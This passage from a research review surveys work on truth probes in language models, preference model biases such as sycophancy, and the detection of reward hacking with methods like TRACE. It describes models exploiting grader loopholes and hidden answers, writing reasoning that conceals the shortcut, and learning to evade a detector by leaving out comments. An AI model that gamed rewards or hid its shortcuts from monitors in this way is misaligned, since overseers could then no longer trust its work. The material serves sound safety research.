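Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned the idea into something easier to measure. Their version drops agents and styles and assumes only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They trained small transformers on pairs of facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices whether the first fact is correct can predict the second better, and with many possible answers the saving per pair approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

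H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the pairs are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to separate true from false. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500. When every pair was correct, the separation never appeared in the fully trained models. This supports the second part of the hypothesis, since the models needed some structure in the data, but it also shows that reliable sources don't have to share a style.

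Evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label means the article presents the event as not having happened, which an accurate article can do. Their test on Llama 3 8B is more persuasive. The model's probability for the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

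*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether one general feature controls truthfulness. The researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but was close to chance at detecting when Llama 3.3 70B had abandoned its earlier answer, right or wrong, to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so the activations do contain a general truth signal. But pushing the activations along that general direction made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth helped. This fits poorly with a single truthful persona that governs answers on every subject, though it could still be compatible with several narrower personas.

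In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) build on the hypothesis. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The main axis of variation in the model's activations cleanly separated the two groups, with the default assistant near the honest roles. Probes restricted to the three main axes usually transferred better between datasets than ordinary probes. Because Mahadik and Skapars chose the roles and wrote the instructions, the grouping may not reflect how the model organises its training text. They leave open whether it is an artifact.

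### What a model treats as true while playing a role

If the truth signal in a model's activations came entirely from the persona it had inferred, changing the persona should change the signal. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the closest test of this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, although they didn't set out to test Joshi's hypothesis. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and false statements the person would have rejected.

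They induced the characters with an instruction in the prompt, with biographical examples in the prompt, with finetuning on 300 answers in character, and with a more intensive method called Open Character Training. For comparison, they used a model with *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, leads to bad behaviour on many other subjects. A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also presented each false claim as the model's own earlier statement, challenged it, and separately checked whether the model would reason from the claim.

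| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern claims the character would have believed. The truth score in the last row is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, where the shift was largest.

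Ordinary role-play changed what the model wrote much more than it changed which claims the model's activations marked as true. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the model finetuned as Darwin says that the aether exists, then withdraws the claim when told that many experts disagree, saying in character that he is no physicist. The role still affected the activations somewhat. For all 15 characters, prompting and finetuning lowered truth scores less for claims the person would have believed than for claims the person would have rejected.

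These results count against the view that the truth signal is only the inferred persona. They fit better with the mechanism in Joshi's arithmetic model, which computes both answers and uses the persona to select which to write. The comparison is imperfect because Darwin, though mistaken about some things, was not the kind of unreliable source Joshi and colleagues had in mind.

Emergent misalignment is closer to Joshi and colleagues' finetuning on false answers, and it did move the truth signal. But the misaligned model still made almost no false claims on neutral subjects, so it had not become untruthful about everything. Joshi and colleagues reported no probes of their finetuned Alpaca models, which leaves open whether the truth signal moved in those models too.

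All of this depends on the probes measuring truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note that Sturgeon and colleagues placed the false statements in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions both as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested whether existing probes could separate true answers from false ones when both followed the same character prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, one probe scored 0.901 when the prompts were different but 0.328 when they were the same. Many probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions. When the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it, nearly all of the earlier probes ranked the false answer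 as more truthful.

A new probe, trained partly on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B with the shared character prompt. This supports the main finding of Sturgeon and colleagues, because the model's activations still separated fact from falsehood in a context where it would normally have answered as a flat-earther. But von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounding features remain undiscovered. One earlier probe passed all three of their tests for known confounders on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

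## Joint papers on reasoning, preference models and reward hacking

Joshi co-authored five further papers on reasoning, preference models and monitoring misbehaviour. He was not the first author of any of them, but he and Xinpeng Wang contributed equally to the one on reward hacking. Another of the five, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026), is about lightweight monitors that check for harm across a series of requests instead of judging each request alone.

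### Deductive proofs and graph search

In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (2023), Saparov, Pang and colleagues tested whether language models can write proofs that differ from the examples in their prompt (out-of-distribution, or OOD, proofs). Joshi was fourth of seven authors. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), which reused the dataset, describes it as extending an earlier one by Saparov and He to a complete set of deduction rules and to proofs that combine them. A program generates the problems, which are about invented creatures such as wumpuses, so a model can't rely on remembered facts. The four models in the study could combine rules, but they had difficulty with proofs longer than the examples. They also needed a demonstration of proof by cases or by contradiction before they could produce one.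 In newer work, models still occasionally get proof by cases wrong, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reported that their proof strategies more often omit crucial details than contain outright logical errors.

Writing a proof also involves search, because a wrong turn early on can lead to a dead end. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) studies search through a graph puzzle. The model receives a list of one-way links between numbered points, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path to the goal. Random graphs make poor training data because the goal is usually only a step or two away. When trained on graphs designed to prevent shortcuts, a six-layer transformer became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. The researchers disturbed the model's internal connections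 one at a time and found that it stores, for each point, a set of other points reachable from it. If 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, a layer can merge the two sets and record that 1 leads to 5. Merging can double a set at every layer, so six layers could expand a set from one point to 64. But this became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and the share of successful training runs with eight-layer models fell almost to zero. In a separate test on graphs of up to 31 points, larger models didn't learn more reliably. Writing out the search one step at a time made the task easier, but the models still struggled on larger graphs.

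Later theory suggests that the obstacle is training rather than architecture. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so the distance grows exponentially with depth, much as in the merging method. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up, and can apply it to unseen graphs. This requires carefully curated training data and a model width that grows with the graph. Saparov and colleagues had suggested that other training procedures, such as starting with easier examples, might help.

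### What preference models overvalue

A preference model is trained on human choices between answers and used to score new answers. Developers use the scores as the reward when they train a chatbot, or to compare finished chatbots. In the usual formula, if two answers to a question have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

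These models can learn spurious correlations from their training data, just as the NLI models in Joshi's earlier work did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined five features that a preference model might mistake for quality:

- length, when the extra words add nothing;
- list formatting;
- unnecessary jargon;
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user;
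- vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

Long answers may also contain more information, so comparing them with short ones wouldn't show that a model rewards length. The researchers had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to strengthen one feature, and then rewrite the result to weaken that feature again. They compared only the two rewrites, so that any side effect of rewriting, such as more polished prose, would be present in both and the comparison would stay fair.

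They made 100 pairs for each feature. Questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy". The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

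Bharadwaj and colleagues report two figures for each feature. Skew is how often the model prefers the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Both are necessary because a model and a group of people could each choose the jargon-filled answer half the time but never on the same pairs, which would give them equal skew but 100% miscalibration.

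The study covered four reward models, which are preference models used in training, and three general chatbots asked to pick the better answer. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Models disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness, but on only 12.6% for lists, which people liked about as often as the models did. The three chatbots were especially prone to choosing sycophantic answers, doing so roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Across the five features, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

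Some of this disagreement is noise in the human judgements. The published agreement rates, which count a 2–1 vote as two-thirds agreement, imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs. The figure for vagueness was about 57%, but those judges were three of the authors, who knew what the study was about. Some pairs also differ in more than one feature. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics and the specific one is continuous prose, so a model that scores lists highly might choose the vague answer for its format.

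Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data to find out where the preferences came from. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that the models may have exaggerated slight patterns in the data. That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it, and the imbalance for jargon is small.

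Their remedy is a form of counterfactually augmented data, the method whose weaknesses Joshi had studied with He He. They take a training pair in which neither answer has the feature and use GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people rejected. They then train the reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

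| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight rises for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection. This is likely, because the added feature is always in the losing answer of the new pairs, so the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. That works for jargon, which people usually disliked, but not for lists, which they usually liked.

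Training on vagueness, jargon and length together also worked, bringing the skew for jargon down to just over 23%, close to the human figure. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9% on average. The experiments used single questions in English, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown how much better its answers would be.

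### Reward hacking and hidden shortcuts

A chatbot trained with a reward model that overvalues length can raise its score by padding its answers. This is a simple case of reward hacking. Developers usually can't measure what they want (the true reward), so they have to train on an approximation (the proxy reward), which makes it possible for a model to do well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

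Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking *explicit* if the written reasoning reveals it, and *implicit* if the reasoning looks like an honest attempt. In one of their examples, the task is to find the most carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard. The prompt begins with "0.", which looks like a question number but is the correct answer. The model calculates that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126, leaving 2. It then answers 0, on the grounds that the horse always pays more than it earns. Its reasoning is muddled, but it never mentions the number at the start of the prompt.

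The paper's measure, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the problem. The length of the reasoning doesn't reveal the effort, because a model can write a long explanation for an answer it already has. TRACE instead measures how early the model could have earned its reward:

1. Cut the written reasoning short at several points.
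2. At each point, add markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer. For maths problems, sample five answers.
3. Score the answers with the proxy reward and take the average.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

Suppose an honest model and a hacking model both solve a problem, and five forced answers at each point give these average rewards:

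| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Hacking model | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the honest model an area of 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0/2) = 0.325. The hacking model's area is 0.25 × (0.6/2 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0/2) = 0.95. Wang and colleagues count a response as suspicious if its area is above the model's average score before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards its answers. If that average were 0.4, they would flag the hacking model's response but not the honest model's.

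### Results in maths and coding

Wang and colleagues built loopholes into the training of small models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. In maths, they either put the correct answer at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number, or used a grader that accepted any negative number. In coding, they either included a solution in the prompt, with an instruction not to use it, or used a grader that accepted any program containing the word "else".

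They also needed to identify which responses were hacks. When the prompt contained the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. When the grader was faulty, they regraded the response with a correct grader.

The baselines were two larger language models, one with 72 billion parameters for maths and one with 32 billion for coding, that read the full reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. Wang and colleagues report that TRACE improved on them by more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in coding. For a model trained with the answer in every maths prompt, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while the baseline levelled off at about 0.7. In the equivalent coding test, TRACE scored 0.6 and the baseline scored below 0.1. When only some of the maths training problems had a loophole, TRACE's F1 score was above 0.8.

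The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal reward hacking. The model often worked through the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end, so the text looked almost the same as an honest attempt. But when forced to answer early, it already gave negative numbers. Larger monitors did somewhat better, but a 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than a 14-billion-parameter one, and stronger hacking models were harder to catch.

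Reading the model's reasoning could reveal a shortcut when using it took effort. If the prompt gave the answer as "3x3+3" instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation, and the large monitor could catch it. TRACE is therefore most useful for the simplest shortcuts, which leave the least evidence in the text.

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score, and a language model that compared the groups correctly identified the disguised problem numbers. It failed when the groups came from the text-reading monitor instead, so the TRACE groups were more informative. Wang and colleagues describe this as unsupervised discovery, but in the prompt printed in their appendix, they told the language model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that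 the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

The measure also depends on problems that require written reasoning, and works less well if a model can guess the answer, as with multiple-choice questions. A model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem will look as if it is reward hacking. If the model was already using hints before reinforcement learning, the threshold will be too high and will miss cases. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach a model to hide its shortcut until the end of its reasoning, though they didn't test this.

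### Adaptations and rival methods

The most direct later test of TRACE is *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which Xinpeng Wang co-wrote. The paper compares TRACE with a method based on gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. The researchers grouped responses with similar gradients and had a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspect 16 examples from each group to decide which group was hacking.

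In coding, the gradient method reached an F1 score of about 80%, TRACE about 60% and a text-reading monitor about 10%. On multiple-choice logic questions, where Wang and colleagues had expected TRACE to be weaker, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 40%. In maths, TRACE reached at most 53% early in training, before hacking became dominant. Wang and colleagues had begun their maths test only after the hacking model had overtaken an honest one, which probably explains much of TRACE's near-perfect score in their study. However, the gradient method has the advantage of some labelled examples, and it did worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks.

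TRACE needs a grader to score the forced answers. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether each forced answer matched the model's own final answer. They gave a small model 50 school maths problems, once with the answer as a hint and once without. The model typically settled on its final answer after 3.2% of its reasoning with the hint, and after 72.7% without it. The timing separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model had not learned to hack through training, and Shen and colleagues did not compare their method with TRACE on the same problems. Their measure can also flag an honest model that finds a problem easy.

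Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite TRACE as earlier work in *HACKTRACE*, but their method is separate and they do not compare it with TRACE. Their detector reads the activations a coding model already produces while writing a program, so it doesn't have to generate forced answers. They trained it on labelled examples from 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, with prompts that encouraged shortcuts. The labels mark attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeeded, whereas TRACE looks for reward earned early and so would tend to miss a model that deletes a failing test but still doesn't pass.

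Combined with simple features of the finished code, the detector scored 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and took about 8 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues also used a detector's score as a penalty during training, which Wang and colleagues had only discussed. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. But when the penalty was based on word frequencies, the model learned to write shortcuts that the detector missed, as Wang and colleagues had feared. It did this largely by leaving out comments, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. Nobody has yet shown which outcome a TRACE penalty would produce.

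Text-reading monitors are still useful. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 5,021 examples from several public datasets, and the best two classified more than 93% correctly. For the four strongest models with complete results, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on two datasets in which models use tools over many steps. One of those datasets, from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), is also called TRACE but is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' measure. Wang and colleagues tested their TRACE only on single answers to maths and coding problems, and suggest that more complex loopholes may require asking the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of forcing an immediate answer.
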